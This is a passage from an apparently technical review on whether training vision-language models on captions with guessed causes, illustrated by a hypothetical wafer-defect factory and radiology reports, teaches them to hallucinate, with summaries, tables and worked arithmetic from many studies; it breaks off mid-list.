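The most direct case for training on inferences comes from research on everyday images. *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang et al., 2022) presents Sherlock, a dataset of *abductive reasoning*, which means finding the most plausible explanation for incomplete evidence. Crowdworkers marked clues in images, such as wet pavement, and wrote an inference from each, such as "it has rained recently". The dataset has 363,000 of these pairs on 103,000 images.

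The workers also rated their confidence in each inference, calling 31% definite, 51% likely and 18% possible. Other workers checked 17,000 pairs and found 97.5% acceptable, meaning that the inference was reasonable. They had no way to check whether it was true. Hessel and colleagues write that they don't endorse particular inferences as correct.

Their best model trained on both halves of each pair, with the prefix "clue:" before descriptions and "inference:" before guesses. Given about 1,000 candidate inferences for a marked part of an image, it ranked the right one first 33.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the same model trained on inferences alone. The gain is small, but it suggests that labeled descriptions and guesses can share a training set without interfering with each other. The prefixes didn't include the confidence ratings, though, so a "definite" inference had the same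 prefix as a "possible" one.

Hessel and colleagues also found that a short description can omit information needed for an explanation. They gave a text-only model the human-written clue and had it rank plausible inferences. On a scale where 0 is chance, its agreement with human judgments was 19.3, compared with 27.1 for the best model with access to the image and 42.3 for people's agreement with one another. For example, one worker inferred from chipped paint and rusty umbrella poles that the furniture stays outside at night. A reader of the clue wouldn't know that this was beach furniture. A longer description might have mentioned the beach, but its writer would have needed to anticipate that it mattered.

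*VisualCOMET* (2020) applies a similar idea to 59,000 film stills. It separates descriptions of what is happening now from inferences about what happened before, what will happen next and what people intend. The model starts each inference with a marker for its type. Adding descriptions to the training helped here too. When a model was given only the image, human raters judged 34.4% of its inferences likely, and this rose to 38.2% if it had also learned to describe the present event and the place.

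A plausibility check can reject true causes as well as accept false ones. The workers who wrote about earlier and later events had watched short clips from before and after the still, so they had evidence that the image didn't contain. Raters who saw only the still rejected about 16% of the human-written inferences about earlier events. Some of the rejected inferences were probably careless, but others may have been accurate and only looked unlikely from a single frame.

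More recent work still focuses on plausible explanations. *Black Swan* (2024) tests models on videos of unexpected events, and defines the goal of abduction as finding the most likely explanation in typical circumstances. If a vase has fallen over, a black swan might have flown in and hit it, but the model should prefer a more ordinary explanation. The paper also tests *defeasible* reasoning, in which new evidence can overturn an earlier conclusion. *AbductiveMLLM* (2026) trains a model using a language model, which proposes explanations from which the system selects the best, and an image generator, which steers the model towards visually plausible outcomes. Training for plausibility could produce good first guesses, but an engineer with a new edge ring would probably check the common causes anyway, and needs the most help when the cause is unusual.

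### When a guess reads like a finding

The main objection to all this is that a plausible guess and a confirmed cause can look identical in training text. Suppose two plants have the same mix of causes as our hypothetical factory, and each needs captions for 1,000 edge rings. Engineers at plant A trace every ring to its cause and record it. Experts at plant B look at the maps and write down the most likely cause, so all 1,000 of their captions name etching as the cause.

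No one could tell which plant a single caption about etching came from, and training treats its words the same way in either case. Reviewers like Xie and colleagues' factory workers or Ni and colleagues' expert panels would have no reason to reject any of plant B's captions, since etching is a sensible explanation for each ring. The quality of the writing wouldn't help them either. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model's fluent explanation can hide a lack of causal understanding.

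A model trained on all of plant A's captions, however, would learn that etching causes about half the rings, while one trained on all of plant B's would learn that it causes nearly all of them. Plant B's model might be right more often, because always naming the most common cause is more accurate than guessing each cause in proportion to how often it occurs. But it would have no examples of rings caused by deposition or wet processing, which plant A's model would have learned are possible causes. It would therefore give little further help to an engineer who checks the etching tool and finds nothing wrong.

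Most scratches have the same cause, so the problem is smaller for them. A dataset that treats every defect the same way will therefore either leave out good explanations of scratches or include bad explanations of rings.

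## The case for marking inferences or supplying the missing evidence

Causes could also stay in the training text if the writer marks each one as an inference or someone supplies records to check it against. Marking only lets the reader know that "etching" is a guess, while a reliable log can make answers more accurate, as it did for the edge rings in our hypothetical factory.

### Brackets around objects a model may not see

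In *HallE-Control*, an early and thorough attempt to mark ordinary objects inferred from photographs, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that some invented objects are useful. If a cat's paw sticks out from under a door, a robot should infer the rest of the cat and leave the door alone. They therefore wanted a model that could flag the objects it inferred, or omit them on request.

Zhai and colleagues worked with LLaVA, an open vision-language model that had learned to write detailed captions from examples by GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote those examples without seeing the pictures, using human annotators' short captions and lists of objects, which included things that are hard to make out, such as people behind a train window. Zhai and colleagues suspected that LLaVA's visual encoder missed many of these objects and that the model therefore learned to predict them from the surrounding words.

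To find such objects, they used RAM, a model that tags images with the objects it recognises. RAM sorted each picture's listed objects into those it could find and those it couldn't, as a rough stand-in for what LLaVA's encoder could see. This gave them two training sets:

- about 10,000 new captions, in which GPT-4 mentioned only the objects that RAM had found
- about 23,000 of the original captions, with brackets around every object that RAM had missed, as in "a keyboard and a [mouse]"

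They then froze LLaVA and trained a single new layer just before the step that scores possible next words. Write *B*(*x*) for the list of numbers that LLaVA has computed by that point, and *H* for the scoring step. The new layer is a matrix *W*, and a control value ε sets how strongly it acts:

word scores = *H*( *B*(*x*) + ε · *W* · *B*(*x*) )

During training, ε was −1 for captions with only found objects and +1 for bracketed captions. After training, a user can set ε to any value in between, and at 0 the layer does nothing.

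### Where the 44% comes from

Zhai and colleagues report a 44% cut in hallucination compared with LLaVA-7B. They measured this in a separate experiment without the control layer, in which they fine-tuned LLaVA on the bracketed captions alone. The fine-tuned model captioned 100 images, and GPT-4 compared the objects in its captions with annotators' lists.

| Objects counted | 7B: share false | 7B: objects per caption | 13B: share false | 13B: objects per caption |
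|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, all objects | 25.3% | 9.31 | 16.0% | 8.92 |
| Fine-tuned, bracketed only | 63.9% | 1.66 | 62.3% | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuned, unbracketed only | 17.1% | 7.63 | 11.6% | 7.23 |
| Fine-tuned, published overall score | 14.0% | 9.22 | 9.9% | 8.52 |

The 44% is the fall from 25.3% to 14.0%. But the formula for the 14.0%, given in an appendix, counts a false object as an error only if it has no bracket. Bracketed objects still count towards the total, which lowers the percentage.

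We can undo this with the other figures in the table. The original 7B model mentioned about 2.36 false objects per caption (25.3% of 9.31). The fine-tuned model mentioned 1.30 without brackets and 1.06 with them, 2.36 in total. So it invented as many objects as before and put brackets around 45% of them. For the 13B model, the total rose from 1.43 to 1.65.

Whether a bracketed object should count as an error is debatable, and *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) does not treat "possibly a bird" as an assertion that a bird is there. Bracketed objects were false 64% of the time and unbracketed ones 17%, so a reader who skipped everything in brackets would do better than with the original captions.

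Nearly all the bracketed objects in the training captions were in the picture, because human annotators had listed them, but nearly two thirds of those in the model's own captions were not. Presumably the model had learned what people tend to keep on desks and in kitchens, but couldn't see whether this desk had a mouse. The same would happen with causes. Even if engineers had confirmed every cause in the training text, a model that saw only the map would still be wrong about the cause of half the rings.

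Here are the results for the control layer itself. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that the captions mention.

| Model | Control value | False objects | Captions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Original model | 25.3% | 82% | 33.6% |
| 7B | +1 | 26.6% | 89% | 32.8% |
| 7B | +0.5 | 27.9% | 85% | 34.0% |
| 7B | −0.5 | 24.9% | 81% | 35.9% |
| 7B | −1 | 20.9% | 76% | 33.9% |
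| 13B | Original model | 16.0% | 64% | 33.4% |
| 13B | +1 | 14.6% | 65% | 36.1% |
| 13B | +0.5 | 14.4% | 65% | 32.3% |
| 13B | −0.5 | 13.8% | 66% | 33.1% |
| 13B | −1 | 6.4% | 43% | 34.4% |

For the 7B model, the strictest setting cut false objects by about 17%, and three quarters of its captions still contained at least one. The 13B model's result looks much better, but some false objects probably went uncounted, because its training captions kept their brackets and GPT-4 was instructed to ignore bracketed objects. Nearly all of the 13B model's improvement also comes between the −0.5 and −1 settings, so the control is not very gradual.

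Too many brackets are also a problem, because few people would check them all. One sample caption at +1 describes a kitchen with more than 40 bracketed items, including several vases and bananas.

### From objects to causes

RAM can check whether an image contains a mouse, but no tagging model can detect uneven etching in a wafer map. A tagging model would put every cause in the "not found" group, whether the defect was a scratch or a ring. The brackets would then carry no more information than Xu and Lian's "root cause" tag or the "potentially caused by" in IMDD-1M's caption template.

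To be useful, a mark on an inferred cause must reflect how often that cause is correct for a given pattern. Estimating this requires confirmed causes for only a sample of wafers. Suppose engineers trace 200 randomly chosen edge rings and find that etching caused 100 of them. The true share is then probably between 43% and 57%. The plant could write "etching, about 50%" for all 1,000 rings in its training data and, after a similar count, "mechanical handling, about 90%" for scratches. It would have to redo the count for edge rings after replacing its etching tools.

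Later work on controlling captions mostly hasn't taken this step. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) scores candidate captions as the model writes and lets a user trade off false objects against missing ones. It covers only objects, mainly because a program can check those easily. *VIBE* (2025) goes further by separating what a video shows (a smile) from its interpretation (joy) and using the prompt to set how much interpretation a description may contain. But this doesn't ensure that the interpretation is accurate, since a smile on a tearful face may mean sadness.

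*CaVe-VLM-CoT* (2026) labels claims by source. The model must cite the image for its observations, and each reasoning step must begin either with a reference to a retrieved document or with "From domain knowledge". The etching claim would get the second label, which at least shows that it didn't come from the map. But a claim about the cause of a scratch would get the same label, even though domain knowledge is much more reliable there.

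Some doubtful phrases don't need a permanent label because another look at the image can settle them. In *Re-Aligning Language to Visual Objects with an Agentic Workflow* (2025), a language model marks a phrase as uncertain if the caption doesn't support it, then writes questions about the picture. Checking the picture again can settle a phrase like "a book with the word 'Fix' on it". A question about etching would add no evidence, because the only image to check is the same map.

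### Confidence as a number

A bracket is all or nothing, while the chance of error varies. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, trained a medical model to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each report or each sentence. For sentences, let *p* be the confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let *f* be 1 if the radiologist's own report supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from a constant factor, the training reward is

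reward = *f* · log(*p*) + (1 − *f*) · log(1 − *p*)

Under this rule, a model gets its highest average score by stating its true chance of being right. If "etching" is right for half the rings, a stated confidence of 50% averages −0.69, while 90% averages −1.20.

The researchers measured the average gap between confidence and correctness, where 0 is ideal. For whole reports, the gap was 0.64 when they simply asked the model for a number, 0.21 after fine-tuning on reports with a correctness score attached, and 0.11 after training with the reward. For single sentences, the gaps were 0.44, 0.45 and 0.24, respectively.

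The 0.45 result is a reason for caution about putting labels in captions, because that also means fine-tuning on labeled text, which didn't help at all for sentences. However, the sentence labels were only right or wrong. Graded labels such as "about 50%" might work better, as the scores for whole reports did.

Even the best version's confidence scores separated supported sentences from unsupported ones only moderately well. The reference reports supported 42% of all 6,317 sentences, 56% of the 2,106 with a confidence of at least 8, and 64% of the 53 with a confidence of 10. Discarding every sentence that scored below 10 would leave almost no report, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead.

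The reward also depends on the reference text. If a plant used its experts' guesses as the reference, and the experts had named etching as the cause of every ring, the model would get the highest reward by naming etching with certainty.

Radiologists' own hedges are another possible source of graded labels. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) collected 42 common hedging phrases, such as "likely", "may" and "cannot be excluded". Four language models judged which phrase in a pair expressed more certainty when used in real sentences. The researchers used these judgments to rank the phrases and converted the ranks into probabilities, then did the same for 2,066 uncertain findings. On average, six doctors agreed with the ranking on 78% of 50 test pairs.

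These probabilities measure how certain the wording sounds, so they are useful only if the writers were well calibrated. In wafer inspection, if an expert wrote "probably etching" about every ring, every ring would get the same high probability.

Rabaey and colleagues also added findings that were implied by a report but not mentioned in it. If a report gives heart failure as the diagnosis, their method can add an enlarged heart. Doctors chose additions that occur in more than 80% of such cases, but some would still be false for a particular patient. The equivalent for wafers would be adding "ring at the edge" to a description because the report lists etching as the cause.

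### Whether a model knows what it saw

All of these schemes rely on the finished model to apply its labels correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested a basic version of that ability. While a model processed an image, they altered its internal activity to represent an unrelated concept, such as "airplane". They then asked the model what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

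Of six vision-language models, only Gemma-3-27B reliably named the injected concept without claiming to see it. It did so in 35% of trials with a blank grey image, and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected. When the image showed an object, its success rate fell to 3%. Stronger injections didn't help the model recognise the concept as a thought, and at twice the usual strength it reported the concept as visible in 51% of trials. Injected objects appeared in up to 87% of ordinary captions of real photographs.

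The test is artificial, since in practice nobody injects "etching" into a model that inspects wafers, and it doesn't measure how often models confuse the two on their own. But it suggests that a label such as "observed" is weak evidence when it comes only from the model that made the claim.

A reader can partly make up for bad labels by checking the image. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by giving 40 volunteers 15 seconds to find the wrong word in a short description. Everyone noticed a false "cloudless", but only 20% caught the false claim that a boat was made of wood. The researchers classed 351 errors as obvious and 219 as elusive, and found a direction in the models' internal activity for each kind. Weakening activity along either direction reduced both kinds of error, usually one more than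 the other, depending on the model.

Their results also show that a model can hallucinate less mainly by answering "Uncertain" more often. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain" when asked whether a description fitted the image. In the smallest model, suppressing the direction for obvious errors lowered the probability of a wrong answer on those errors by 32 percentage points. The probability of "Uncertain" rose by about 26 points, and that of the right answer by only 6. In another model, the probability of a wrong answer fell by 35 points, and that of the right answer rose by nearly as much.

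"Uncertain" would be the correct response when the cause can't be determined from the map. The errors that Pang and colleagues describe all contradict the image, so a patient reader could eventually find them by checking it. A wrong cause can't be found this way, so reliable labels matter more for causes than for visible objects such as boats.

### Giving the model the patient's history

*Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* also tests whether giving the model the information the radiologist had reduces made-up comparisons with earlier scans. The model receives other views from the same examination, the reason for the examination, notes on technique, and up to two earlier studies with their reports.

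The researchers trained one version of MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, with this context and another without it. They then had both write reports without context, so any comparison with an earlier scan would have no basis. They counted reports containing at least one of 33 words and phrases such as "unchanged", "new" and "worsening". With context in training, the share fell from 22.9% to 10.7% in findings sections and from 43.8% to 25.8% in impressions.

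Neither version had the earlier scans during this test, so the improvement must come from training. A model trained with the earlier scan can learn to write "unchanged" when the two images match, rather than just because the word often appears in reports. A model might likewise learn when to name etching if each caption that names it came with the log that showed the fault.

The word count is a crude measure because its list includes "prior" and "comparison", so a report that correctly states "no prior studies for comparison" would count as a false comparison. The two versions also differed in other added context, so the earlier scans may not account for all of the improvement.

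Deleting the comparisons from the training reports would be easier, but the model would then never learn to report a real change. Supplying the history also means that a hospital has to keep supplying it when the model is in use. On the main test set, a score for clinical accuracy in findings rose from 40.2 to 43.4 when the model had the context in both training and use, but only to 40.6 when it had the context in training alone.

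Unsupported comparisons remain a problem in newer systems. A small exploratory review in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found them in 8 of 22 cases.

### Equipment records for wafer defects

The nearest equivalent in chip-making is *SemiFA*, whose training reports came up earlier. In the full system, one component describes the defect and another looks for the cause. The second is designed to receive recent equipment alarms and sensor readings, such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and radio-frequency (RF) power. It also gets the five past cases whose images look most similar. LLaVA then writes a ranked list of possible causes, with evidence for each.

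Equipment records are the right kind of information for telling one edge ring from another, but the test doesn't show that they lead to the right cause, because none of its five cases had a confirmed cause to compare with the answer. The author also wrote the records himself from experience. GPT-4o graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on how specific, actionable and well grounded they were. The average score was 2.74 with only a description of the defect, 3.60 with records and past cases, and 3.73 with records alone. One criterion rewards references to equipment states and identifiers, which a model can hardly make without records.

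In one sample report, the system attributes a ring-shaped defect to a fault in the coating step and recommends checking a nozzle on the coating equipment. It also mentions an RF alarm from an earlier etching step, but the paper gives this kind of alarm as an example of evidence for uneven etching. An engineer who reads quickly might think the alarm supports the advice to check the nozzle.

Fine-tuning LLaVA on 790 of the training reports didn't help either. The model repeated memorised templates or produced malformed reports, so the system uses the original LLaVA. We therefore still don't know whether training on causes based on better evidence improves explanations of wafer defects.

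A better test is possible when the true causes are known. *CausalTrace* (2025) ranked possible causes from sensor data on a prototype rocket-assembly line with known faults. Its average score was 0.92, where 1 means that the correct cause always came first. *SemiFA* needs this kind of check, although a small prototype line is simpler than a chip factory with hundreds of steps.

### Missing, misleading and over-trusted records

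An alarm is evidence for a cause only if it appears less often when nothing is wrong. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) gives an example from software. Some servers write the word "Failure" in their logs during routine memory clean-up, so an automatic filter flagged those logs as abnormal in 82–87% of fault-free periods. When the same messages appeared during real incidents, the server that wrote them was the cause only 8–15% of the time.

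Suppose there is a 50% chance that etching caused an edge ring, and that an alarm on the etching tool goes off in 90% of the cases where it did. If the alarm also goes off in 80% of the other cases, it raises the probability of etching to only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%. If it goes off in just 10% of them, the probability rises to 90%. A training caption that mentions the alarm would look equally well supported either way, so the people assembling the data need alarm records from ordinary days as well as bad ones.

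Records can also be missing. *SemiFA* produces a partial report when a database is down, so its explanation might then rest on the image alone. The system logs the error internally, but the paper doesn't list it among the report's contents. To prepare a model for this, training data could include examples in which the records are missing and the answer is that the cause is unknown.

Wrong records may be the most dangerous, because models tend to rely more on text than on images. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models on chest X-rays with misleading context. Misleading preliminary notes led them to change 78% of the answers they had got right from the image alone. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) also found that text dominated models' decisions, and that even irrelevant reports influenced them.

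This is a particular risk for *SemiFA*, which saves each finished case as a precedent for later ones. If it wrongly attributes one ring to etching, that guess may be used as evidence for the next similar ring, and after a few rounds several past cases might appear to agree. *SemiFA* describes the growing collection as self-improving, but it would be safer to save a cause only after a repair or follow-up test had confirmed it.

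## Whether training on unsupported statements teaches a model to invent

The harm from a guessed cause in a caption depends on what the model learns from it. The model might learn only word associations, such as that "etching" and "ring" often appear together, or it might also learn to guess as freely as the caption writer did. The next-word training objective suggests that it will learn to guess, and experiments with other kinds of unsupported text mostly support this.

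### What next-word training rewards

Suppose a model has written captions for 1,000 edge rings that all look alike. It names etching as the cause in 640 captions, deposition in 120 and wet processing in 40. The other 200 only describe the ring. A smaller model then trains on these captions.

For each caption, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gave to the text. Let *p* be the share of captions that name a cause, and *q* the probability that the small model names one. The average penalty for this choice is

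−*p* · log(*q*) − (1 − *p*) · log(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Here *p* is 0.8. A cautious model that names a cause only 1% of the time gets a penalty of 3.69, while one that names a cause 80% of the time gets 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model away from caution and towards the caption writer's own rate.

The same reasoning applies to which cause the model names. Since the rings look alike, the best it can do is copy the proportions in the captions. On a new ring it will name etching 64% of the time, deposition 12%, wet processing 4% and no cause 20%.

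The true causes don't enter this calculation at all. In our hypothetical factory they are etching for 50% of rings, deposition for 30% and wet processing for 20%. Of the small model's cause claims, 80% name etching, 15% deposition and 5% wet processing, so the share that is right is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 45.5%

About 44% of all its captions would name a wrong cause.

Real training only approximates this, and the output also depends heavily on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. If the program always takes the most probable continuation, the model will name etching as the cause of every ring, and the share of captions that claim a cause will rise from 80% to 100%. People often choose this setting to make output more predictable, but it can make guessed causes more common than they were in the training text.

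### What separate questions change

Now suppose the same guesses go into answers to "Why did it happen?", while answers to "What is visible?" are meant to contain only descriptions. Some descriptions will probably still name a cause, as they could in Xu and Lian's method, so let's assume 2% do.

| Training text | What the user asks for | Answers that name a cause | Named causes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
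| Mixed captions | A description | 80% | 45.5% |
| Separate answers | A description | 2% | 45.5% |
| Separate answers | The cause | 100% | 45.5% |

Separating description from explanation in the training data nearly removes causes from the model's descriptions. But a user who asks about the cause gets the same guesses as before, and now always gets one, because no training answer declined to give a cause. A vague request such as "Tell me about this wafer" resembles neither training question, so it's hard to predict which kind of answer the model will give.

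The last row will improve only if the answers themselves change. Better evidence would raise the highest accuracy possible for rings, and answers such as "The map doesn't show the cause" would give the model an alternative to guessing.

### Answers to questions a model can't answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested almost the same prediction on text in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions usually have. They called this an intelligent "blind guess" and expected a fine-tuned model to fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

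Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions sorted by how well the original model could already answer them. In one version of the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards choosing all four letters equally often, and the second towards half B and half C. The rest of the training was the same, so the unfamiliar examples must have caused the difference.

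A second experiment used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another model, trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, increasingly gave that reply instead. Kang and colleagues also trained a model on just as many "I don't know" answers without reserving them for unfamiliar questions, and its replies didn't depend on how familiar the question was.

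This last result matters for wafer data because the cause of an edge ring is an unfamiliar question for any model that is given only the map, however much it has learned about chip-making. Adding "The map doesn't show the cause" to a random tenth of all captions would probably teach a model to say so about a tenth of the time, for scratches as well as rings. The sentence has to be added to the captions of patterns that leave the cause open.

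Kang and colleagues found a similar effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. They gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost it 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so. With no penalty for declining, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 60%. A wafer model scored this way would earn the most points on average by naming mechanical handling for a scratch (90% in our example) and declining to name a cause for a ring (50%). But the scoring would need confirmed causes rather than experts' guesses.

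### What new facts do to old ones

Other studies of text models test whether teaching a model unfamiliar facts damages what it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained new facts. The model learned the new-fact examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that hallucinations appear at the same time as the new knowledge, and that mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly helps.

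Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with newer models and looked for the cause of its result. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it never got right. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand reached 93% early in training, while it was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they trained it only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

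Kaplan and colleagues conclude that interference, in which a new fact disturbs the stored facts most similar to it, is a main cause of the damage from training on unknown facts. They taught a model invented facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Facts about the places with realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, but a million facts about the places with random codes did almost no harm. If the model were copying a habit of answering whether or not it knows, both sets of facts should have done damage.

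This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because the two teams measured different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Kang and colleagues looked at questions it had never been able to answer. Together, the results suggest that training on guessed causes, such as 640 captions blaming etching, could teach a model to guess about rings and also weaken what it already knew about their other causes. The second harm is more speculative, because Kaplan and colleagues studied facts about things like capital cities and the languages of books.

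They also found two ways to limit the damage:

- Updating only the model's attention layers, which control how it combines information from different words, kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%. The model still learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.
- Penalising the model for drifting away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and it still learned nearly all the new facts.

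Updating only the attention layers might not work for a plant that wants a model to learn the vocabulary of wafer inspection without the guesses. The new facts in these studies were isolated, so the model had to memorise each one. "Edge rings come from etching" is a single pattern repeated in hundreds of captions, so a model could learn it much faster. Stopping training early, before the model has absorbed many new facts, might fail for the same reason.

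### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

Chest X-rays provide the closest natural experiment with images. A model that sees only the current scan has no basis for a radiologist's comparison with an earlier one, just as a wafer map gives no basis for blaming etching. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the public collection MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". At least one appeared in 76.3% of the reports, although some uses, such as "degenerative changes" in the spine, do not refer to earlier scans.

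Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model, RadTex, on the same collection. A word filter found references to earlier scans in 43.0% of RadTex's generated reports. The team then deleted every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and retrained the model from scratch. References to earlier scans in the generated reports fell by 99.8%, to roughly one report in a thousand.

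That matches the arithmetic, but the result is less conclusive than it looks, because the same filter deleted sentences from the training text and counted such sentences in the output. Quigley and colleagues describe the deleted sentences as those containing "prior" or "compar". A sentence such as "The heart size is unchanged" contains neither, so it could have stayed in the training text and gone uncounted in the output. A sample report from the final model, which was trained on the filtered text, still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance".

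Deleting the sentences also reduced a score for clinical accuracy by 4.0%, probably because many of them contained findings as well. For example, deleting "The effusion is larger than on the prior scan" removes the information that there is fluid around the lungs. However, the part of the model that processes images became slightly better at recognising diseases, with its score rising from 78.7 to 79.3 out of 100.

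Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons and keep the findings. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two methods. In one, a classifier called FilBERT flags sentences that refer to earlier scans, and GPT-3 rewrites them. In the other, a model marks individual words for deletion. Rewriting scored 0.56 and word deletion 0.84 for agreement with the hand edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore used word deletion on the whole collection, which cut the number of keywords from 259,376 to 82,074. Word deletion also left some broken sentences, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

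Ramesh and colleagues' report generator scored slightly better after training on the cleaned text. Its best result on one measure of similarity to expert-edited reports rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351. But this is little evidence of whether training text teaches a model to invent, because the generator picks existing reports or sentences that match the image instead of writing new ones. It can only make comparisons that are already in its collection. Ramesh and colleagues also don't give a figure for how often the generated reports referred to earlier scans.

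### When cleaning the text didn't help

In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) got a result that seems to contradict Quigley and colleagues'. They took a model already trained on MIMIC-CXR and fine-tuned it on 19,806 reports from which GPT-4 had removed comparisons, for example by changing "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present". This made no real difference to how often the model mentioned earlier scans.

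What did help was preference training, which shows the model the original report and the cleaned one together. Its penalty is

−log σ( β · [ log( π(clean) ÷ π₀(clean) ) − log( π(original) ÷ π₀(original) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model gives to a report, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β sets the strength, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the model comes to favour the clean report over the original. In two further versions, the researchers gave half weight or no weight to lines without comparisons, so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid the sound parts of the original report.

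| Model | Lines per report that mention earlier scans | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error (33 cases judged by experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on cleaned reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference training, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference training, other lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference training, other lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

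Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't solve the problem, but the model may simply have reproduced references to earlier scans that remained in its training data. They report that GPT-4 removed only about 60% of these references and left 23,169 lines containing them, or about 1.17 per report. The model trained on those reports wrote 1.28 such lines per report.

The match could be partly luck, because the starting model didn't follow its training text so closely. It wrote 1.34 such lines per report, while the researchers estimate that the radiologists' reports on the same test cases had about 3.4, perhaps because the model's reports were shorter. A model doesn't always make unsupported statements as often as they appear in its training text.

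The two studies also cleaned the data at different stages. Quigley and colleagues retrained their model from the start, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used a model that had already learned to make comparisons. A wafer project is more like the second case, because the small model's general training probably included explanations that couldn't be confirmed from the accompanying image. Cleaning the wafer dataset might not stop the model from giving such explanations, especially if a few guesses remain in the data.

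Preference training would be easy to adapt to causes, since Xu and Lian already have two descriptions of each map, one with causes and one without. But it might increase other errors. The half-weight version had the fewest references to earlier scans but also the most reports with major errors, though 33 cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

### Suppressing the habit after training

Another approach adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes and leaves the training text alone. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer this to deleting comparisons from the training text because a hospital can switch the adjustment off when it supplies an earlier scan.

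They started with pairs of reports on the same image, one with comparisons and one without, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two. A language model sorted the differences into groups such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". The researchers found the main direction of change in each group, made these directions perpendicular to one another, and averaged them. The idea is that the medical content varies from group to group and partly cancels out, while the habit of comparing remains. If *h* is the model's activity at some point and *v* is this average direction, the adjusted activity is

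*h*′ = |*h*| · unit( *h* ÷ |*h*| + λ · *v* )

where "unit" rescales the result to length 1, so the adjustment changes the direction of *h* but not its size. A negative λ pushes the model away from comparisons.

On BiomedGPT, a medical vision-language model, the best setting lowered FilBERT's score for references to earlier scans from 0.237 to 0.189. A score for naming the right diseases rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The average number of sentences with a comparison fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, a modest drop compared with the effect of preference training. In the four sample reports, the adjustment also removed much more than the comparisons. One baseline report mentions severe enlargement of the heart and pacemaker wires, but the adjusted version keeps only the fluid in and around the lungs.

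The method didn't help two other models. FilBERT's score got slightly worse with one, a smaller model, and the method had no effect on the other, LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this lack of effect to the way LLaVA-Med combines images and text, but its reports already contained almost no comparison words, so there was little to suppress.

An off switch would also be useful for wafers, because a model should still be able to name a cause when it has an equipment log.

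### Matching captions to what a model can see

All these interventions target one kind of statement. KnowAda, a method from Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, instead looks for any detail that a particular model can't make out. It has three steps:

1. Gemini reads a caption and writes questions about it, typically around 13.
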